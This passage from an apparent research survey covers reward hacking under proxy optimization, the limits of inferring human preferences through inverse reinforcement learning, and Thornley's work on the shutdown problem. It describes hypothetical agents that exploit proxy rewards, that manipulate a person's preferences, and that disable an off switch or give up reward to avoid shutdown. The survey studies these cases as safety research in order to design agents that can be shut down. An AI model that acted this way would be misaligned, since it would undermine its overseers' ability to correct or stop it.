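Karwowski and colleagues point out this weakness themselves: if the bound is too small, their method may give no protection at all. The guarantee therefore holds only if the designers don't underestimate the proxy's error. A bound that is too large is safe but can sacrifice reward. Early stopping prevented the fall in all their experiments, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

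### Penalizing distance from a starting policy

Developers of language models usually limit optimization in a different way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's judgments of a model's answers, and then train the language model to score well on it. To stop the language model from drifting too far, they subtract a penalty proportional to the *KL divergence* between the new policy P and the starting policy Q:

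KL(P‖Q) = sum over outputs x of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The result is measured in nats. Adding such a penalty is a form of *regularization*. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether the penalty works when the proxy reward is the true utility plus an error. Their answer depends on how common extreme errors are. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a large value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

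Suppose the chance of an error above t is t⁻², which is heavy-tailed. An error above 10,000 then has a probability of 10⁻⁸ under the starting policy. Raising that probability to 0.001 costs about 0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻⁸), or 0.01 nats, and adds about 10 to the average proxy reward. Rarer and larger errors are an even better bargain:

| New probability | Size of error | Gain in proxy reward | Cost in nats |
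|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.002 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0002 |

The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the penalty shrinks to nothing. Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible for any heavy-tailed proxy reward with a finite average. If true utility is light-tailed, it stays close to its starting level because the policy has hardly changed. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". (The catastrophe is that training achieves nothing, which could still be better than active harm.)

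The same trick fails when errors have light tails. If the chance of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, the threshold exceeded with probability 10⁻⁸ is only about 18. Making errors of that size happen one time in a thousand still adds 0.01 nats of KL divergence, but raises the proxy reward by just 0.018. A cap on the reward also helps because it limits the size of rare errors. If heavy-tailed errors stop at 100, raising the proxy reward by 10 requires making the maximum error happen about a tenth of the time, which adds roughly 0.6 nats. But Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can distort the goal when real stakes are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading, where an agent with capped rewards would ignore the difference between large and enormous losses.

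They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, utility rises without limit as developers relax the penalty. For instance, if utility and error follow normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 and 2, a fifth of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true utility, however far training goes.

This result needs the assumption of independence. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, utility again follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs whose utility is within 1 of the average, and is zero for all others. The error still averages zero at every level of utility. But the highest proxy rewards now go almost entirely to fairly ordinary outputs with large errors, so selecting for them can't push utility much above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero,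 but it works out at 1.) Some kinds of dependence are harmless. If the standard deviation of the error is 0.9 instead of 2, the highest proxy rewards go to excellent outputs again, and utility rises without limit.

To see which theorem applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random text. They then searched for strings that Starling overrated. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

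So the heavy-tailed theorem is correct but may not describe these models. Kwa and colleagues couldn't search every possible string, and two fairly small reward models are weak evidence about newer ones. The optimistic theorem doesn't describe ordinary RLHF either, because Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that true performance falls when training optimizes the proxy far enough. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and utility aren't independent, since features that inflate a reward model's score also tend to make the answer worse.

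### A penalty that notices rare events

Laidlaw and colleagues change both the penalty and the definition of a good proxy. They require only that the proxy and true rewards be correlated in situations encountered by a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, and the two can differ by any amount elsewhere. They count a policy as reward hacking if it optimizes the proxy and gets a lower true reward than the base policy. Unlike Skalse and colleagues' stricter definition, this one allows a small loss on the way to a large improvement.

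In place of KL, their penalty uses the *chi-squared divergence* χ², which is the average of P(x)/Q(x) − 1 under the new policy. If r is the correlation between the rewards, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

with each gain in standard deviations under the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, and the true reward may have fallen.

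The heavy-tailed example shows why the choice of penalty matters. In the three rows of the table above, the KL cost falls from 0.01 to 0.0002, but the square root of χ² rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, exactly as fast as the proxy reward. The exploit that is nearly free under KL is therefore very expensive under chi-squared. (The bound itself doesn't cover that example, because errors with such heavy tails have infinite variance and so no well-defined correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues assume finitely many states.)

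They also apply the penalty to the agent's *occupancy measure*, the states and actions it ends up encountering, whereas RLHF compares only the choices it makes in each state. Small changes in each choice can add up. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy took similar individual actions but left patients with dangerous glucose levels. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on choices alone can guarantee an improvement.

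In that simulator, the base policy had a true reward of −72,600. Optimizing the proxy without a penalty reduced it to −599,000. A chi-squared penalty on choices gave −74,800, and one on states and actions gave −47,600. These two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer. The type of divergence made little difference for the chatbot, where the true reward rose from 16.37 to 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared, but fell to 9.16 without a penalty.

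These results used the best penalty strength for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify because they knew the true reward. A developer has to estimate r, and whether anyone can learn the true reward from human behavior is a separate question. If the developer estimates r as 0.8 when it is really 0.5, then with a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, they will expect a true gain of at least 0.5 when the bound guarantees only about 0.27. This kind of error weakens the guarantee gradually, whereas a mistake about the angle in the robot example removed the protection of early stopping altogether. Laidlaw and colleagues also note that their theorem doesn't guarantee that a policy with a positive bound exists.

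### Small errors and strong optimization

A reward model can be accurate on average and still be dangerous to optimize. For example, one that overrates one answer in 10,000 by 100 points has an average error of only 0.01, but an agent trained on it may learn to give that answer every time. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a low enough error on the training data guarantees low *regret*, the true reward an agent loses by not following the best policy. But for any fixed level of error, some distributions of training data allow a reward model to meet that level and still produce a policy with high regret. Regularization doesn't fully solve this problem.

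The error can also be small and common. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that rewards the goal but also gives a little reward for a step toward it. Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, but the agent must then wait about 1,000 steps before it can try again, for an average of about 0.1 per step. If the proxy also gives 5 for every step spent at the intermediate stage, the agent maximizes the proxy by staying there and never reaching the goal, so an error one-twentieth the size of the main reward eliminates all of the true reward.

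Cross and colleagues prove the most general result of this type. In their model, training guarantees that the agent's values differ noticeably from human values in at most a small share of cases, and the agent then optimizes the world with ever-increasing power. They show that if the possible states form a continuous, bounded space, then however small that share is, some value function satisfies the guarantee and still leads to the worst possible outcome. This function can match human values almost everywhere but have a narrow spike at the state people like least.

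When there are finitely many states and people regard none of them as perfect, an agent that is wrong about just one state can want the worst one. A railway junction with two switches has four settings, so a test that allows errors in a quarter of cases could miss an agent that wants the trains to crash. With 20 switches, there are over a million settings, and the test would have to rule out a disagreement about even one of them. If people regard some states as perfect, the agent also has to be wrong about all of those to want the worst state. If a quarter of states are perfect and there are at least three levels of value, it would have to be wrong about more than a quarter of all states.

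Cross and colleagues state that their result concerns the limit of infinite optimizing power, and that it shows catastrophic value functions exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They expect the most natural proxies under a strict test to be well aligned, and call the spiked proxy unnatural. Their continuous result also assumes that the test samples states from a smooth distribution. A test that always checked the worst state would rule out total catastrophe, but not outcomes almost as bad.

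They don't work out what happens at limited power, but this is easy to calculate for one of their example optimizers, which multiplies the starting probability of each state by eᵏᵍ, where g is the agent's value for the state and k is its optimizing power. A KL penalty with strength 1/k gives the same policy. Suppose there are a million equally likely states. One is worth 0 to people and 1 to the agent, and the rest are worth 0.9 to both. At a power of 100, the agent reaches the bad state about 2% of the time. At 138 it does so half the time, and at 200 almost always. The conclusion therefore weakens when a penalty keeps the power low, although a 2% chance of the worst outcome could still be unacceptable.

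Cross and colleagues recommend considering *quantilizers*, agents that choose at random from the best few percent of options according to the proxy. A quantilizer that used the top 1% in this example would reach the bad state only once in 10,000 tries. It would also give up some of the benefit of a good proxy.

### What experiments on over-optimization find

In measurements of RLHF, true performance usually rises, then plateaus and often declines, which matches neither of the extremes in Kwa and colleagues' theorems. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this pattern as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the decline is gentler with larger reward models and more training data, which fits the theorems' emphasis on proxy quality.

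In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a formula that predicts performance from the KL budget and the amount of preference data. To test it, they treated a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and used its judgments to train proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula fitted the results with an R² of 97% to 99%. It still fitted when they changed the model sizes, the noise and the optimization method, so the pattern seems robust, at least within this kind of experiment.

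The effect of model size on reward hacking varies across studies. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews evidence that more capable agents often exploit a badly specified reward further, getting more proxy reward and less true reward. It also cites a study of methods that train directly on preference data, in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimized less than one with 1 billion. Both findings can hold if capability helps an agent exploit a fixed mistake but also helps a model learn a proxy with fewer mistakes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policy size made little difference, but they tested only two sizes.

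A more accurate reward model isn't necessarily safer to train against, either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies reward models that write out their verdicts, notes that earlier evaluations already separated accuracy on fixed examples from the performance of a policy trained on the reward. The two can differ because training moves the policy toward examples that the fixed test may not contain, as Fluri and colleagues' theorem explains.

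Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to keep updating the proxy has partial support. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem guarantees improvement at every step only if people can tell which attributes currently matter most, and new ratings may not reveal that.

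Many of these experiments are also idealized. Their "true" reward is usually a larger reward model, because having people judge every output would be too expensive. Laidlaw and colleagues chose not to train a chatbot directly on theirs, because they found that it too could be hacked with enough optimization. Such experiments can show how a weak proxy fails relative to a stronger one, but they can't detect mistakes that both models share.

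## Is it still impossible to infer human preferences once we assume something about human rationality?

A designer who knew what people wanted wouldn't need a proxy reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is an attempt to infer what people want from their behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns a given reward, and IRL reverses this to look for the reward behind an observed policy. This requires an assumption about how people's preferences lead to their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without such an assumption, behavior doesn't restrict the reward at all.

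### Four explanations for a slice of cake

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person's behavior with a reward R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

Suppose that Alice can have cake, toast or fruit for breakfast, and always takes the cake. At least four pairs fit:

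| Planner | Rewards for cake, toast, fruit | What an assistant should serve |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 10, 5, 0 | Cake |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | −10, −5, 0 | Fruit |
| Indifferent: takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0, 0, 0 | Anything |
| Tempted: overrates cake by 8, then takes the highest | 4, 5, 10 | Fruit |

The general proof takes one line. For any reward, there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy. An assistant can't avoid the problem by hedging. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, it can lose at most 2 by serving the wrong breakfast, and it still risks an average loss of 4/3 if it picks a breakfast at random. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, it risks at least half of the largest possible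 loss.

More data wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what Alice would do in every situation. If the cake ran out and Alice took toast, the observer could reject this particular tempted planner, which predicts fruit. But the rational and anti-rational pairs both predict toast, and they agree on every other menu too, because minimizing the negated reward is the same as maximizing the original. An observer who starts out thinking the rational pair is 999 times as likely as the anti-rational one will still think so however many of Alice's choices they see.

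### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Suppose the shortest program for Alice's whole policy takes a million bits. Any program that outputs a fitting pair can be made to output the policy by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward, which might take 100 bits, so no program for a fitting pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits. The indifferent pair needs only the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward, perhaps another 100 bits, so it is within 200 bits of the simplest possible pair. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward also takes very few bits, so simplicity barely distinguishes what Alice wants from its exact opposite.

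However, a pair can be close to the simplest and still be unlikely. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a pair that is 20 bits longer than another is about a million times less likely. To show that simplicity favors the degenerate pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann must also show that the realistic pair is longer, which they only conjecture. They argue that a realistic pair has to specify exactly how strong each bias is, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people from different cultures, and even the same person on different days, disagree about what counts as irrational, so this can't be determined from the policy alone.

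These are good reasons to doubt that the simplest pair would be the right one, but they aren't a proof. If the shortest program for Alice's behavior worked by representing her goals and biases, the realistic pair would be about as short as the degenerate ones. Which pair is shortest could then depend on the programming language, since their lengths would differ by only a few bits.

Evidence other than behavior might reveal more about preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and deciding to stay in with a strong hand. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may want Bob to win, and infer from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her rewards in these two cases are exact opposites. An observer could tell the cases apart by seeing whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner, but would first have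 to know what the parts of her decision process represent.

### What each assumption adds

The impossibility result depends on allowing every conceivable planner, so one test is to rule some out. When Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced IRL in 2000, they assumed that the observed person acts optimally, which excludes the anti-rational and tempted planners. But the observer still learns only that cake is at least as good as toast and fruit. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 for cake, toast and fruit fit the behavior, and so do 10, 0 and 5. Three zeros also fit, because someone who doesn't care might still take cake every day. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), Ng and Russell chose the reward that most clearly separated the observed policy from its alternatives. This rule produces an answer, but the person's behavior gives no reason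 to prefer it to another rule.

A person who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more than a perfectly rational one, because the frequency of her mistakes shows how strong her preferences are. Under *Boltzmann rationality*, the most common model of noisy choice, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Suppose β is 1 and Alice takes cake 66.5% of the time, toast 24.5% and fruit 9.0%. The logarithm of the ratio between two of these percentages is the difference in value between the options, so cake is worth 1 more than toast, and toast 1 more than fruit. Her rewards are therefore 2, 1 and 0, with any constant added to all three.

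Assuming that people choose noisily isn't enough to infer their preferences when choices have later consequences. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy determines only n(k − 1) independent probabilities. Cao and colleagues prove that the n missing numbers are the values of the states, and that any choice of these values is consistent with the policy.

For example, suppose Alice's choices show that going to the gym is worth 1 more to her than staying at home. Exercise has an immediate reward g, and being fit has a reward v one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the observer knows only that g + 0.9v = 1. Alice may enjoy exercise and not care about being fit (g = 1, v = 0), or she may hate exercise and love being fit (g = −8, v = 10).

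A second observation can settle this. For somebody with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5, the gym is still worth 1 in the first case but −3 in the second. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors or two environments that differ in the right way identify the reward up to an added constant, but warn that the calculation can be unstable. An error of 0.05 in the second measurement changes the estimate of v by 0.125 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 5 when they are 0.9 and 0.89.

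The impossibility therefore weakens when we assume optimal choice, and reverses when we assume a known kind of noise and observe it in two suitable settings. These verdicts come from applying the test here. The positive result doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because it assumes a known planner. It also requires two people, or one person on two occasions, with exactly the same rewards.

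### Which ambiguities change decisions?

An observer doesn't always need to identify a unique reward, because ambiguity is harmless if every remaining reward leads to the same decision. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows exactly which rewards each type of data leaves open, and which differences between those rewards matter for a given use.

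A Boltzmann-rational policy provably leaves two ambiguities about the reward function. One is *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracts it, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves. Alice's reward function if she enjoys exercise differs in exactly this way from her reward function if she hates it. In both cases she should go to the gym as long as its benefits arrive one step later. But if a new gym takes two steps to produce the same benefits, it is worth 1 to her if she enjoys exercise and about 0.1 if she hates it. If it takes three steps and she hates exercise, she should stay at home.

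The other ambiguity is in how much each chance outcome is worth. Suppose that Alice takes a train that is on time half the time, and her choices show that the trip is worth 5 on average. Arriving on time could be worth 10 and arriving late 0, both could be worth 5, or arriving on time could be worth 0 and arriving late 10. While the odds stay the same, these differences don't affect what she should do. If the railway improves and 90% of trains are on time, the trip is worth 9, 5 or 1, respectively. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the odds in a new environment differ from the old ones in enough places, the learned reward is almost unconstrained in the new environment.

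| What the observer assumes | What remains open | Best policy in the same environment | Best policy in a new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the planner | Every reward | Unknown | Unknown |
| Optimal choice, with every best action observed | Any reward with the same best actions | Known | Unknown |
| Boltzmann-rational choice | Shaping and chance outcomes | Known | Unknown |
| Boltzmann-like choice in two suitable environments | An added constant | Known | Known, if rewards don't depend on chance outcomes |

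Two environments are not always enough to identify the true reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that they fail when shaping can turn the true reward into the same false one in both.

Even a small probability on the wrong explanation can change what an agent does. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that can manipulate a person into wanting something easy to provide. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 95% chance that only the person's original preferences count and a 5% chance that the new ones count instead. Leaving the person alone is worth 10. Manipulation is worth 6 by the original preferences and 100 by the new ones, for an expected value of 10.7, so the agent manipulates the person.

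### How accurate must the model of people be?

Nobody is exactly Boltzmann-rational, so the positive results need testing too. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) first examined whether an observer who uses the wrong model still learns a reward with the same best policies as the true one. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model does, if the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. Suppose Alice likes cake best, then toast, then fruit, but takes them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. The observer will correctly infer that cake is best but wrongly rank fruit above toast, which matters when there is no cake. The observer gets the full ranking of policies right only if the sole mistake is a wrong β, which rescales the rewards.

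The optimality model assumes that Alice always chooses optimally, so if she once takes toast by mistake, an observer using the model has to conclude that toast is as good as cake. The Boltzmann model fails when the bias is systematic. If temptation makes Alice take cake most often, although fruit would be better for her by her own standards, an observer using this model wrongly concludes that cake is best.

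Skalse and Abate also found that a wrong discount factor can lead to the wrong choice of best policies, but they expected a *nearly* right one to give nearly right results. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that this isn't guaranteed. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies the same way. However small the error in the discount factor, the Boltzmann model can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. The same is true of errors in the assumed probabilities of each action's outcomes.

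In the gym example, suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. The observer can explain her choice with g = 891 and v = −1,000, since 891 − 890 = 1. At the true discount factor, these rewards make the gym worth −9, so an assistant that relied on them would recommend staying home. But this explanation requires enormous rewards that almost cancel out. If the observer knows that v lies between −10 and 10, the gym's value at the true discount factor stays between 0.9 and 1.1, and the assistant makes the right recommendation. In this example, the recommendation can be wrong only if v can be below −100. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but point out that the restriction must not exclude the true reward.

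People may not have a single discount factor. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when day 30 arrives. No fixed discount factor produces this behavior. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a large body of evidence for this reversal, and doubt that any model of human behavior will ever be free of such misspecification.

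Small errors in observed behavior can be just as damaging. Suppose Alice chooses tea 50.25% of the time and coffee 49.75%. If β is 1, tea is worth 0.01 more to her than coffee. An observer whose estimate is off by half a percentage point may conclude that coffee is worth 0.01 more, which is the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's scale. How much Alice would lose by getting coffee depends on β, which the observer may not know. She would lose only 0.01 if β is 1, which makes the rating seem unfair, but she would lose 10 if she is very error-prone and β is 0.001.

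Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They also prove that a tiny error in the model can produce a large error in the reward, but their construction changes the person's behavior at exactly the actions that the observer happened to record. If behavior instead responds smoothly to the reward, they prove that

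expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between true and assumed behavior

where c is larger when behavior distinguishes more sharply between rewards. The smoothness condition (strong log-concavity) roughly means that once an option has become less attractive as some reward rises, it can't become more attractive again as that reward rises further. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

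In their experiments, the inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed model got closer to the true behavior. They tested simulated biases in small grid worlds and a spacecraft landing game, as well as a policy fitted to ten people's play. The people misjudged gravity and tended to crash before reaching the landing pad. However, the unknown reward was always a single number, such as the position of the pad.

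This largely explains the disagreement with Skalse and Abate. Hong and colleagues assume that one reward fits the data best, which excludes cases like the gym, where an observer can trade g against v. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases, and that two rewards can be numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders. The guarantee can also be too loose to use. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, Hong and colleagues' formula allows a KL divergence of about 9 nats, which is as bad as assigning a probability of one in 9,000 to an action the person always takes.

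Small errors in the assumption about rationality are probably manageable when designers already know most of the reward, and dangerous when they are trying to learn it from scratch. Large errors are harmful even in simple settings. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did much more harm than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted agent may walk to a small nearby reward because it can't see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes it can see both will conclude that the small reward is almost as good as the larger one.

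### Can an algorithm learn people's biases?

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming one. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan in small grid worlds. Some of these people were short-sighted, some discounted inconsistently over time, and others were over- or underconfident about the risk of slipping. To avoid the impossibility theorem, they assumed that each person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer knows the rewards for some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In the second case, they first trained the network to plan optimally and then adjusted it to fit the person's behavior.

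They scored each method by how much of the maximum reward an agent would earn by planning with the inferred rewards:

| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, with no rational starting point | 2.6% |

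The last row illustrates the impossibility theorem in practice. When the simulated person was optimal, this method predicted their actions in new mazes most accurately, at 72.4% compared with 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner, but it recovered almost none of the reward. Accurate predictions of people's actions are therefore poor evidence that an algorithm has learned their preferences.

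The advantage of learning biases was smaller than the loss in performance from planning with a neural network. With an exact planning algorithm, the inferred rewards earned 98.1% of the maximum for an optimal person, compared with 86.9% for the network that knew some rewards. But the exact method earned only 8.7% when the person chose noisily, so it depends heavily on the right assumption about how the person chooses. Shah and colleagues concluded that designers need a compromise between learning from data and using what psychologists know about human biases. They used only simulated people, so how well this would work with real people is untested.

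Starting from an optimal planner imposes a *structured prior* over rationality, which makes some planners more likely than others before we see any data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions *normative assumptions*, because nobody can deduce them from behavior alone. They note that people constantly judge each other's preferences and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. A fairly vague prior can rule out the anti-rational Alice, but it has to be much more precise to distinguish an Alice who loves cake from one who regrets eating it.

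### Learning from comparisons

In RLHF, people usually compare pairs of answers, and developers commonly assume that these raters make Boltzmann-like mistakes. Skalse and colleagues prove that if this assumption is exactly right and the data are unlimited, comparisons between pieces of behavior determine the rewards of everything that can happen. Perfectly accurate raters would reveal less. If they always chose cake over toast and toast over fruit, we couldn't tell whether they preferred toast to a coin flip between cake and fruit.

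Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the exact form of the noise. If raters made mistakes 10% of the time however different the options were, developers using the Boltzmann model would infer a difference of about 2.2 from every 90% majority, whatever the true difference was. They could detect this error because the differences wouldn't add up. For example, they would infer that cake was 2.2 better than toast and toast 2.2 better than fruit, but that cake was only 2.2 better than fruit.

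Developers couldn't detect every error in this way. Suppose raters mistakenly add 1 to the value of any answer that sounds confident, and otherwise fit the Boltzmann model perfectly. All the differences still add up, and the comparisons look the same as those of raters who really value confidence. As with the tempted Alice, no number of further comparisons from the same raters will show which explanation is right. Developers could compare the ratings with judgments from people who have had time to check the facts, but they would have to assume that those people are less easily misled.

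## Which conclusions change if agents do not maximize expected utility?

Most of the theorems so far describe agents or people whose preferences fit a single utility function. This requires *completeness*, the axiom that for any two gambles, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. The usual defense, called a *coherence argument*, is that an agent that violates the axiom can make a series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own standards, so a capable agent will learn to satisfy it.

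### Can someone exploit gaps in an agent's preferences?

Suppose the warehouse robot can't rank a scratched parcel against a late one. Let A be a parcel that arrives an hour late, A+ one that arrives half an hour late, and B one that arrives on time but scratched. The robot prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between B and either of them. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) calls this lack of preference a *preferential gap*. It differs from indifference, because a robot that was indifferent between A and B would prefer A+ to B.

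A trader offers the robot B in exchange for A+, and then A in exchange for B. The robot has no preference against either trade, so it may accept both and end up with A, which is worse than the A+ it started with. If it flips a coin to decide each trade, this happens a quarter of the time. The trader can then sell A+ back to the robot for a small fee and start again. Philosophers call such a scheme a money pump.

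The robot can protect itself by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, it refuses to swap B for A. Thornley defends a more general strategy called resolute choice, in which the agent makes a plan and sticks to it. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that this is irrational because a preference between two options shouldn't depend on the past, yet a robot that had never held A+ might swap B for A. Thornley replies that engineers only need to know whether such an agent is possible, and it clearly is. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes a related defense, Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, as a complement to Thornley's approach.

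The reply seems right about exploitation, but the rule can keep the robot from shutting down when asked. Suppose the robot turns down the chance to stop after ten deliveries, and somebody then asks it to stop after nine. It has no preference between working all day and stopping at either point. But stopping after nine is worse than the option it turned down, so the rule requires it to keep working.

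The coherence argument therefore shows less than its defenders need. An agent with preferential gaps needs some rule for handling sequences of choices, but this rule doesn't have to be a utility function. (For other challenges to treating AI agents as goal maximizers, Thorstad points to Adam Bales's 2025 paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?*)

### Why useful agents would care about shutdown

Thornley's theorems show what completeness does in the shutdown problem. In the basic setting, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press. Thornley assumes that the agent:

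- ranks two options the same way whatever else is available
- thinks at least one step ahead
- doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it tried to manipulate the button
- doesn't care about shifts of probability between outcomes it is indifferent between
- has transitive preferences
- prefers a higher chance of whichever outcome it prefers

These assumptions imply that an agent that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. They do not include completeness. An agent with no preference either way would have no such reason to interfere.

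Completeness makes that lack of preference rare. Suppose an agent can find between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, which gives 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. Suppose also that it prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If the agent's preferences are complete, it lacks a preference between two runs only when it is indifferent, and one extra fact in either run would then create a preference. Each short run can therefore be exactly as good as at most one long run, so the agent must have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. Each of these preferences could give it a reason to manipulate the button.

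Thornley calls the exact equality that would avoid this a knife edge. Utility indifference is an attempt to maintain that equality by adjusting the agent's payoffs.

Making an agent give something up in order to manipulate doesn't solve the problem if the agent is patient. Suppose the agent would rather earn 10 now and 10 later than earn 10 now and then shut down, and would give up 1 now to earn 3 more later. By transitivity, it prefers earning 9 now and 13 later to earning 10 now and then shutting down, so it will accept a loss now to avoid shutdown later. Thornley proves that more patient agents will give up more, and an agent with no patience wouldn't be very useful.

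### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley proposes deliberately dropping completeness. The agent should have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST), where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent and its length is the time until shutdown. The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four at either length, but it would have no preference in any of the 36 pairs of different-length trajectories.

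An agent in the real world can rarely be sure when it will shut down, so it chooses between gambles that give some chance to every length. Thornley (2025) argues that a competent agent won't pay to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them. A POST-agent will therefore never pay to change when it shuts down, a property called *Neutrality*. Suppose the warehouse robot can spend the time of one delivery disabling its off switch:

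| | Parcels if it stops at noon | Parcels if it stops in the evening | Chance of running until evening | Expected parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 20 | 10% | 11 |
| Disable the switch | 9 | 19 | 90% | 18 |

A robot that maximizes expected parcels disables the switch, but a neutral robot leaves it alone because it compares 10 parcels with 9 and 20 with 19.

With some further assumptions, Thornley derives a stronger rule for comparing gambles X and Y that give some chance to the same lengths. The agent chooses X if

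Σ u(X given length l) > Σ u(Y given length l)

where each sum runs over the possible lengths l. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear, so the agent acts as if it couldn't affect them. It can still invest. Given a choice between $1 now and $3 later if it is still running, it compares 1 + 1 with 0 + 3 and invests.

This rule ranks all gambles over the same set of lengths, so the agent's preferences are complete over the options Thornley expects it to face in deployment. The money pump above wouldn't work on the agent when it chooses among those options.

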